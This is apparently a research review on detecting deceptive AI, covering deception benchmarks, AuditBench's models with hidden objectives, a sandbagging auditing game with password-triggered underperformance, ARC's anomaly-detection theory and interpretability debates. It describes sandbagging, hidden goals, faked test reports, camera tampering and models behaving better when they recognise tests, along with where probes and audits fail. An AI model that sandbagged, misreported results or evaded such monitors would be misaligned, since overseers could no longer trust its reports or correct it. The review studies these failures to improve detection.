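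It can be hard to tell a lie from an obeyed instruction. In an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset, models were asked a question about viruses, told that the correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and instructed to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave the wrong letter, which looks like a lie told to prevent harm, but then explained that it was deliberately trying to frustrate the user. Smith and colleagues think the wrong letter was probably a compromise between refusing and following the required format. The benchmark's developers have since toned the prompts down.

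A model that says something false in a test may also just be playing a role. Another MASK scenario casts the model as a Secret Service agent who must tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said everything was secure and described its own rigid posture and steady voice as a novelist would. When asked who would be likely to write MASK's prompts, Gemini very often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made Gemini suspicious, so these guesses don't prove that it knew the scenario was artificial when it responded. The insider-trading test used for the Apollo probe has the same weakness because it makes the model play a trading bot called Alpha.

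Backdoored models are useful for testing detectors because researchers know exactly which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. But a method can do well on them by exploiting something that only backdoors have. For example, Erik Jenner notes that fine-tuning a model on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors. It makes no sense against a scheming model, because the trusted data would be the normal training data that the model has already seen. He suggests that inputs designed to fool a network may be better test cases, since nobody trained the network to fail on them.

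Models with hidden objectives are probably the closest stand-in. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them with fourteen kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess. Smith and colleagues note that training on documents doesn't always produce the intended belief, and that researchers can't check by asking once a model has learned to deny it. Researchers have to look for indirect signs instead, such as the feminine word endings used by a model that believed its user was female. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning alters a small, readable part of a network, so their models may be easier to catch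 than one whose bad tendencies developed throughout training.

A high score on any of these stand-ins is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch natural deception. A low score can also mislead, because a detector that responded only to strategic deception would correctly not flag a model that was reacting automatically to a trigger.

### The anomalies have to come from somewhere

Anomaly detectors are appealing because developers can build them without examples of bad cases, but testing them still requires some, and a person has to choose those. If developers try ten formulas and keep the one that scores best on the chosen cases, they have in effect used those cases as labels. The final score is then weak evidence that the detector would catch anomalies nobody chose.

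Even the choice of layer can matter a lot. One task in the Alice and Bob experiments by Johnston and colleagues is to identify which hemisphere a city is in. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.513 when averaged over layers, close to chance, and 0.616 at the best layer, the tenth. A developer with no labelled examples of Bob's answers could not have known to use the tenth layer.

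The improvement may not even be real. This was one of the tasks on which Llama never learned Bob's rule, and picking the best of many layers tends to produce a decent score by chance. Suppose a detector has no signal, and its AUROC at each of 32 layers varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the layers were independent, the best would score about 0.60 on average. Real layers are strongly correlated, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still inflate the detector's score.

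Mistral gives a cleaner example, because it did learn Bob's rules. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.549 over layers and reached 0.726 at layer 25. On the hemisphere task, layer 25 scored 0.796, slightly below the average of 0.812. A developer who had chosen layer 25 by testing on a known anomaly in the first task would have gained nothing on the second.

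### Holding out whole kinds of failure

A fairer test would keep entire kinds of failure away from the developers. For the refund assistant, a separate group might collect reports that hide a failed test, reports based on an edited testing tool, and reports that invent a reason for skipping a test. The test would then run as follows:

1. The group seals all the failures, sorted by kind. If the developers need some for practice, they get every example of one kind and none of the others.
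2. The developers fix the layer, the formula and every other setting using trusted data only.
3. They set the threshold on fresh trusted reports so that it flags, say, 1% of them.
4. The group opens the sealed cases once and reports the catch rate for each kind, along with the false-alarm rate on harmless but unfamiliar work.

Step 2 is difficult. The developers could pick the layer that raises the fewest alarms on unfamiliar harmless reports, but this would favor a layer that never raises an alarm, even on deceptive ones. Averaging over layers is safer, though it performs somewhat worse than the best layer alone when that layer is much better than the rest.

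A group testing a detector should report the catch rate for each kind of deception separately, because an average can hide a near-total failure. Catch rates of 96%, 92%, 88% and 4% average 70%, but the detector would miss almost every case if the fourth kind were the one that occurred in practice. Small samples also leave the catch rate uncertain. If a detector catches 18 cases out of 20, its measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

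Parts of this protocol already appear in published work. Hollinsworth and colleagues fixed their threshold before testing probes on the two models with identical denials. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their auditing tools on only six of their fourteen hidden behaviours, although their headline results combine all fourteen. Their two showcase examples suggest why results on new kinds of failure should be reported separately, though two examples can't establish a pattern. In one, a sparse autoencoder helped expose a bias against AI regulation, one of the six behaviours used for development. In the other, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, a behaviour kept out of development. None of the tools that read activations helped, but a black-box tool exposed the behaviour in nearly every run.

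### Blind audits

A blind audit comes closer to real use, because the investigators don't know whether anything is wrong with the model or what it might be. In 2025, Anthropic ran one in which four teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Three teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* reports that the team with only black-box access failed.

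Later that year, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test to hide an ability. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging. One of the two sandbagging models, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama that imitated a much weaker Llama unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, failed at hacking puzzles when the prompt described its tools in the usual format, but did better if the indentation was two spaces instead of four.

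The other three models were harmless, but the red team had tried to make them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a large model that was underperforming. To win, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to both models that were doing it and at most 50% to the harmless ones. It also had to support its accusations with evidence that a referee could follow.

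The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase and classified one of the five models correctly. It accused Oak and all three harmless models, and declared only Cedar fit to deploy. In a second phase of 80 hours, the rules allowed the team to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple but lost confidence in its case against Oak, so it classified two of the five correctly. The table shows how each method performed.

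| Method | The two sandbagging models | The three harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, and some odd tool failures in Oak | Many false alarms, including on Yew |
| Trying different prompts | An 8-point improvement in Oak, but less from Cedar than from Yew | Improvements as large as those of the guilty models |
| Deception probes | Clearly raised scores on Cedar, but no usable result on Oak | False alarms on Baobab's double negatives and on Maple |
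| Training on one correct answer | Cedar's hidden ability returned, but there was no time to try Oak on the hacking puzzles | Baobab also improved by 10 points on science questions |

The probes were arguably the best method of the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on their results. The team had tested them on held-out training examples and on models told to sandbag, and still couldn't be sure what the probes had learned to detect. Better testing beforehand might have changed the verdict on Cedar, even with the same probes.

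Maple's false alarm shows the risk of relying on a trusted set. The blue team had compared Maple's scores with those from a small collection of harmless conversations. When Taylor and colleagues repeated the comparison after the game with a larger and more varied collection, the alarm disappeared. An anomaly detector would be at least as vulnerable to this mistake, because the trusted set is its only source of information about what is normal.

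The blue team had done much better in a practice game with simpler models. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no harmless model. Those models lacked the distracting habits, which suggests that a benchmark without harmless oddities will make a detector look better than it is. The red team had also directly taught the sandbaggers to underperform, so they could be easier or harder to catch than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. The exercise had only ten models and one blue team, which is too few to provide reliable error rates.

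*AuditBench* replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which allowed many more trials. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and each tool had sixteen runs on each model. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which was black-box, raised the rate to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format.

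Access to activations helped much less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the agent's success rate by three or four percentage points compared with chat alone. One tool, which adjusted activations to make models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the adjusted models confessed to faults they didn't have.

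These results reflect how well the agent uses its tools as well as what the activations contain. On the model that faked solutions to coding problems, the sparse autoencoder found features related to programming-contest formats, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. A stronger investigator might have followed the clue. The white-box tools didn't include a deception probe or an anomaly detector, so the results don't show how well either would have worked. They show that a tool can reveal something relevant without improving the final verdict, which testing the tool by itself would miss.

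### Wait for better tests, or pay for them

One response is to hold back investment in anomaly detection. If no available test can distinguish a detector that catches deception from one that catches Bob, building more detectors will produce more scores that nobody can interpret. Jenner, who favours the research, lists this among the reasons against it. He writes that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor substitute for the real problem, and that it might be hard to tell whether it is. Researchers could also spend years improving scores on imperfect benchmarks. Johnston and colleagues found their results too inconsistent to predict performance on real tasks, and say that performance could fall to chance.

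The other response is to fund the benchmarks first. Jenner thinks they are much easier to build for anomaly detection than for interpretability, because scoring an alarm doesn't require anyone to judge whether an explanation gives real understanding. He would use many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and look for methods that do well on all of them. Some would use unusual mechanisms already present in ordinary models, and others would use models trained to evade the detector. For probes, FAR.AI's deception team similarly asks for larger and more varied datasets and better ways of validating results.

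Missing ground truth affects both anomaly detectors and probes, so it is no reason to move money from detectors to probes. Smith and colleagues note that it also affects methods that simply question the model. The case for funding benchmarks seems stronger, because better test cases would help all three. Measurement tampering is a sensible place to start, because people can label those cases without knowing what the model believed or wanted.

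## The attempt to define an abnormal reason mathematically

The detectors tested so far rely on statistics that work on some tasks and fail on others, and developers can't predict which. ARC, the small research group that Christiano leads, wants a mathematical definition of what it means for a network to produce an output for an unusual reason, and an algorithm to apply it. A detector built on that definition might keep working on systems far more capable than any person. Four years after Christiano proposed the idea, ARC has no such definition. It has largely set anomaly detection aside to work on the more basic problem of explaining why networks behave as they do.

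### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's vault example, an AI could use the network's predictions of what the cameras will show to choose a plan for guarding the diamond. But a plan that ends with a photograph of the diamond in front of each lens would look as good as one that keeps thieves out.

Christiano's proposal begins with a training set in which the diamond appears safe and really is. The network's predictions follow a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras agree from different angles, and the diamond stays the same over time. ARC wants to know why the network produces that pattern. The explanation Christiano wants would describe how the network works, referring only to the weights and the inputs, so "because it was trained to match reality" would not be enough, though it is true. The explanation might amount to saying that the cameras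 pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image doesn't change, but the usual explanation for why it stays the same no longer applies, because the atoms in front of the camera were not stable. The explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them far, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind. Christiano suspects that nobody could steal the diamond without breaking the usual explanation.

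### Two sensors that agree

Nobody expects to prove theorems about what a network with billions of weights will do, so ARC needs explanations that are weaker than proofs. It uses heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. ARC calls this the presumption of independence.

Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Around one million, roughly one number in 14 is prime. If whether one number in a pair is prime were independent of whether the other is, both would be prime in about one pair in 190. That estimate is somewhat low, partly because a number two above an odd prime can't be even, but mathematicians can correct for this. The argument is not a proof, but it convinces most mathematicians that there are infinitely many twin primes.

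The same reasoning applies to the vault. Suppose it has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and each reads "safe" on 90% of days. If they were independent, both would read "safe" on 81% of days. In fact, both do so on 90%. The difference is their covariance:

covariance = 0.90 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.09

If the two sensors were independent, their covariance would be zero. The diamond explains why it is 0.09 instead. Let the diamond count as 1 when it is in place and 0 when it is gone. It is in place on 90% of days, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If both sensors follow the diamond, their covariance equals this variance, which accounts for the entire 0.09.

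Suppose a thief takes the diamond, puts a photograph in front of the camera and leaves a weight on the plate. Both sensors read "safe", which is 1, or 0.1 above average. If the readings followed the diamond, they would both be 0, or 0.9 below average. The usual explanation is therefore off by 1 on each sensor, though it is exactly right on a day without tampering.

This calculation is easy because it includes a variable for the diamond. In a real network, nobody has labelled the part of the computation that represents the diamond. ARC hopes to identify that part as whatever normally makes the sensors agree.

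### Finding an explanation

To build a detector this way, ARC would need to do four things:

1. Find an explanation for the network's normal behaviour.
2. Check cheaply that the explanation accounts for that behaviour.
3. Decide whether the explanation also covers a new case.
4. Distinguish different mechanisms that produce the same output, without using far more computation than the network does.

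ARC can't yet do any of these for a language model. The first depends on two conjectures. One is the no-coincidence principle, which states that every surprising fact about a computation has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says a version of this is very likely true, because people have eventually explained almost every surprising computational result in mathematics and physics. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who wrote *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, is more doubtful. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he points to the Hadamard conjecture, a simple claim about grids of plus and minus ones. Most mathematicians believe it, but ARC looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and couldn't find one.

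The other conjecture is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than training the network. Christiano gives this less than even odds. He notes that mathematicians could both find and explain thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, now finds much more complicated behaviour, and he hopes it can find the explanations too. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already called finding explanations the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

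ARC wants to build the explanation while the network trains. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Michael Winer, explains why. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a finished network were like that, studying its weights would be hopeless, but an algorithm that tracked the training could record each piece of structure as it formed. This approach could be expensive for developers. Matolcsi points out that if a company were still building on an old base model, ARC might have to ask it to train a new one from scratch.

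### Checking it without relying on samples

ARC's explanations may be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable to people, so an algorithm has to use them to predict what the network does. The obvious alternative is to run the network on N random inputs and average the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a good explanation always allows an algorithm to do at least as well in the same time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle, and its accuracy requirement is:

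average squared error ≤ variance of the output / N

The average is over many questions about the network, because an explanation written for a single question could simply contain the answer.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which gives 1,048,576 combinations, and a simple heuristic argument puts its average output at zero. An algorithm tries 100 combinations and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 / 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until the explanation gave a reason to expect 1 elsewhere. This makes sense for a model that may behave well only when people are checking, though it would seem perverse for an ordinary program.

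Explanations could be especially valuable for estimating the probability of rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three events, each with a probability of one in a million, and an explanation shows that they are independent. The probability of all three is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that directly by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

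ARC's clearest successes so far involve random networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a simple network with randomly chosen weights, without running the network. The method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling in both theory and practice. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve these algorithms.

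A random network hasn't learned anything, so these results don't show that the method can explain learned behaviour, let alone deception. ARC has also worked on small trained networks, including some that find the second-largest number in a list. But ARC says in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that doing so for AlgZoo, its collection of very small trained models, would be a huge milestone.

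### Deciding whether the explanation covers a new case

A network's behaviour usually has many causes, and people won't know which are bad. Christiano suggests assuming that the bad causes account for less than a small share, ε, of the behaviour in a carefully prepared training set. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour could then be the complete set of good causes. The detector accepts a new case only if every such set explains it.

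Suppose the diamond appears safe in 90% of training cases. In 70% of all cases nobody tried to steal it, in 19.9% the lock held, and in 0.1% the cause was something nobody has examined. If ε is 1%, a set of causes must cover 99% of the 90%, or 89.1% of all cases. No set can reach 89.1% without the lock, so the detector accepts a new case in which the lock held. But a set can reach 89.9% without the unexamined cause, so the detector flags a new case that depends on it.

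This rule can also flag ordinary cases. If the diamond appeared safe for a thousand equally common harmless reasons, each would account for only 0.1% of the effect. The detector could leave out any one of them, so it would flag every case. Christiano thinks researchers can manage this problem by making ε smaller or by having the AI choose plans that work for the usual mix of reasons. He is more concerned that the detector may flag a new and legitimate defence of the diamond, so he proposed using the camera and the pressure plate together.

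The example also assumes that the causes are separate and have known shares, which isn't true of a real network. Christiano hoped the same idea would extend to more complicated explanations, but four years later, Winer writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, much less provided serious evidence for it.

### Telling two mechanisms apart

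Even with a good definition, it might be impossible in practice to tell whether an output came from the usual mechanism. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether

aⁿ mod n = a

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three happen to divide 560.

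In this analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to the diamond appearing on camera. A prime passes for the normal reason, while a Carmichael number passes because of a series of coincidences, as a tampered camera might show a convincing picture. If an AI searched for a number that passed the test and also had some property that was rare among primes, it might well return a Carmichael number. Someone with only the Fermat test could not tell it from a prime.

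Better tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so this is not a true counterexample to ARC's hope. But mathematicians used the Fermat test for many years before they found them, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. Similarly, gradient descent might learn to predict convincing camera images without anyone being able to learn how to detect tampering. ARC's post gives about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

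If no efficient way to recognise tampering exists, other ways of understanding the network won't find one either. The post therefore suggests fallbacks, such as making it harder to fool the sensors than to do the task properly. For example, the refund team could run its tests on a machine that the assistant can't change. The post expresses unease about relying on this, because the most capable systems would still benefit from tampering and only physical defences would stop them.

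Researchers can study simpler versions of the problem now. One of Christiano's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Patterns called gliders move diagonally across the grid. In training, a sensor near one corner fires and another near the opposite corner fires 200 steps later, always because one glider has passed both. The detector must notice when two separate gliders produce the same timing by coincidence. Christiano also suggests a harder version of the usual backdoor test, in which the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor. If the defender won reliably, he would consider it meaningful evidence that mechanisms can be told apart.

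### Estimating risk instead

ARC's current plan is to use explanations to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. This doesn't require defining an abnormal reason. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing before then would show nothing wrong, but an estimate based on how the model works might still reveal the risk.

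Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of this plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner". He thinks it would solve deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while pursuing other goals) if it worked, but he can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

Good estimates could still serve as a kind of monitor. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, ARC suggests estimating the probability that an investigation of a particular incident would find something horribly wrong. The refund team could estimate the probability that an engineer who reran every test on a clean machine would find a failure. If the assistant's reasoning made a false report more likely, that probability should rise, even though the algorithm has no concept of lying.

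This works only when the investigation would expose the problem. If a model could deceive the investigators too, the estimate would stay low. ARC would then need to ask about the diamond itself rather than what people will observe, which brings back the original problem of defining the normal cause of an observation. ARC has some ideas for doing this, but the same discussion calls them "far from a complete story".

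### A former researcher's objections

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he came to doubt the plan. ARC recommends his critical posts to its readers. His objection about false alarms applies to any detector of unusual reasons, but *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also questions whether ARC can decide what an explanation should explain.

GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after the word "Barack". The full reason involves an election and a lot of other history that isn't inside the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept some facts about its training data without explaining them. But it can't also accept without explanation that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, because deception could be the reason. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC would separate the facts an explanation can accept from the ones it has to explain.

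At the time, ARC planned to score explanations by how well they covered the important facts, and to search for the best one with limited computing power. Matolcsi worried that the search would use that power on the wrong things. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity explains both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations might try to rediscover Newton's theory and run out of computing power before it found the model's reasons for deceiving people.

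In one reply, ARC compared the search to ordinary training, in which a model memorizes some facts and derives others without anyone specifying which. ARC argued that a search that followed training closely enough would treat deception as something to explain, since the model itself arrives at deception by reasoning. Matolcsi was not convinced, because ordinary training succeeds by finding whatever predicts the data well and may produce a scheming model in the process. ARC's search would have to explain the scheming reliably, even when doing so did not improve its account of the model's performance.

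In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a different answer. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a pure computation, and to accept unexplained facts only about the data. For a chess program, ARC would have to work out how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of beating a particular opponent, instead of accepting without explanation that a queen is valuable. Its estimate would have to be more accurate than one obtained by playing the games.

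The explanation also no longer has to include every detail. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs but uses only ten of them, and it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation needs to record only which ten inputs matter, and the estimating algorithm can work out the 49% by trying the combinations. ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the data that are sufficient. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

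This gives ARC a clearer but harder goal. According to the reply, the agenda now looks much more ambitious, and more of the difficulty comes in its early steps. ARC has also done little work on separating facts about the data from the model's own computation. Another ARC researcher had hoped to postpone that problem, but agreed after discussing it with Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method for AI safety could avoid it.

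Explanations that refer to goals are also a problem. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. A similar explanation for the diamond appearing on camera is that a competent AI wants it to appear there, but this is equally true if the AI has tampered with the camera. Matolcsi saw no clear rule for how much of an explanation could take this form, especially if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work. ARC agreed in its reply that a second AI might not be trustworthy, and said that the plan offers no guarantee about systems that an aligned AI builds.

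ARC often studied a simpler problem that avoids defining "unusual". Researchers have a slow model they trust and a faster one they don't, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The detector has to notice the difference without running the slow model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi doubts that even this is feasible. A fast chess program may often choose the same move as an exhaustive search of every possible game, but he can't imagine matching parts of the program to parts of the search well enough to tell when the program is losing on purpose.

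Matolcsi estimates the chance that the ambitious plan will work at about 0%, and says his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He still thinks the work may produce a useful technique by accident.

### A benefit that detection scores do not measure

Christiano now gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks the work is worth doing because there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will stop working before AI reaches that level. Once those methods stop working, people might not recognise malicious behaviour even if someone pointed it out to them. Labels and human review would then be of little use, which is a problem for probes, which rely on labels, and for anomaly detectors that send their alarms to people.

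ARC's explanations are meant to work without a person reading them, so in principle they could be used even on models that nobody understands. Christiano, who leads the project, personally estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the overall risk by about 2%, for example from 20% to 19.6%. But ARC lists only five full-time researchers, and Christiano thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

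An AUROC on today's models can't measure this benefit. A deception probe that scores 0.99 might fail on a much more capable model, and ARC has no detector to score yet. Someone who expects current methods to fail may reasonably fund ARC, but there is little reason to fund it if the main goal is to catch misleading reports from current coding agents.

That argument doesn't support the anomaly detectors that exist now. Nothing in ARC's theory suggests that the Mahalanobis distance will keep working as models become more capable. The theory doesn't use that distance, so the distance's failures on Llama don't count against the theory. Christiano wanted both kinds of research in 2022, and he thought that experiments might produce something practical even if it didn't work at every scale. But a practical detector could succeed even if the general theory failed, so a funder should judge them as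 separate investments.

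## What full understanding and black-box methods offer instead

ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use even if nobody can read them. Other researchers want explanations that people can understand, and the most ambitious hope to explain nearly everything a model computes. If they succeed, anomaly detectors will be unnecessary, because the refund team will be able to find out why the assistant wrote "all tests pass" instead of measuring how unusual its activations were. Other methods require much less understanding and are already useful. Some translate activations into ordinary sentences, and others rely entirely on what the model writes and does.

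### An MRI for AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal of an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, correct the problems through training and scan it again, as a doctor might before and after treating a patient.

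Amodei argues for looking inside models because their behaviour proves little. He compares testing for deception by questioning a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He also thought the debate had become polarised because researchers couldn't settle it by detecting deceitful thoughts inside a model. Some people found the theoretical arguments about deceptive AI compelling, and others found them laughable.

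Two advances had made Amodei optimistic. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Researchers had also begun to trace circuits, which are groups of features that work together. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be 3% of them. Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

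Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bet strongly that a true MRI for AI would exist within five to ten years, but he worried this might be too late, because extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Meeting the 2027 target would require less than full mechanistic understanding, since a scan could find most problems without explaining most of the network. Anomaly detection would still be useful, because a scan for lying, power-seeking and other known problems could meet the target but miss failures nobody had named. An anomaly detector would be redundant only if researchers could explain nearly everything in the network.

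### Proving that nothing is there

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied in May 2025. He argued against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. Nanda had once believed this claim, which is stronger than Amodei's. He agreed that faking thoughts seems much harder than faking words, but he thought people who rightly distrusted behavioural tests weren't holding internal methods to the same standard. Without a breakthrough, he expected neither approach to be highly reliable against AI far more capable than people.

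The tools for reading a network make errors, and researchers have no ground truth for counting them. Sparse autoencoders miss some features, and people can misread the features that the autoencoders find. Nanda also thinks that models contain some tidy structure along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb and special cases. He guesses that deception would be in the tidy part, but he can't be sure. A capable model might also learn to organise its computation so that the tools couldn't read it.

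These errors matter most when a search finds nothing. Suppose the refund team thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a hidden habit of deceiving users, and a search of the network finds no sign of one. If the search detects such habits 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. If it detects them only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%. The team can't tell which figure applies without testing the search on known cases of real deception, and hardly anyone has such cases. Nanda is therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is deceptive than to show that it isn't.

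In the comments, one reader proposed a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain deception. The reduced model might still be good enough to do research or oversee other models. Another reader agreed in principle but said that existing explanations accounted for only about 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they covered.

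A further reply questioned what "understood" would mean. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that the feature labels don't capture, for instance in the exact strength of each feature. Many rules of thumb that each make sense alone could also combine to do something nobody expected. But the main doubt was whether anyone could get near 99.9%. Until someone does, an anomaly detector has the advantage that it can use activations nobody knows how to interpret.

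Nanda's alternative is to use several imperfect methods in layers. A probe that needs little compute could check everything and trigger a more resource-intensive test when it fires. The summary of his July 2025 interview with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast gives the similarly modest aim of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, which should help people "muddle through" if other techniques fill the gaps.

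The value of an extra layer depends on whether it misses the same cases as the others. Suppose a monitor that reads the refund assistant's chain of thought misses 20% of hidden failures, and an internal detector misses 40%. If the misses are unrelated, only 8% of the failures get past both. If the internal detector misses everything the monitor misses, 20% still get through and the second layer adds nothing. An anomaly detector with a mediocre AUROC could be worth having if its mistakes differed from those of the probe and the text monitor. Researchers can measure this only by running all three on the same cases.

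### Judging interpretability by what it can do

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task on current models that can stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Exploratory projects get a time limit, ideally two weeks, after which the researchers must find a task that tests what they think they have learned.

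*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them, so the tests no longer measured how it would behave elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to test awareness, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had a very incomplete understanding of the network, and their best direction came from one pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the effort the field had put into them.

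DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It later concluded that it had learned little from this measure, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more by testing predictions about particular tasks. For example, it expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. When researchers already knew what they wanted to study, the team found that building a dataset for it worked better.

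That distinction fits the case for anomaly detection quite well, since the main appeal of anomaly detection is that it might catch failures nobody has named. But by DeepMind's standard, an anomaly detector would still have to find something useful on a realistic task, and a high AUROC on Alice and Bob would not be enough.

The approach depends on choosing good tasks. The team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit statements such as "I should lie now", but still miss strategic deception. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects more generally that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for using them. Before developing their theories, Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how those theories would change the world. In 2026, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* called the approach "quietly broken",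 although it accepted that work with no promised benefit is hard to justify when safety problems are urgent.

### The reply from the ambitious side

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal in a personal essay that appeared the same month, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He gives two reasons for trying to understand a network fully. First, full understanding would help researchers choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. Second, a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works. Gao compares the alternative to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away.

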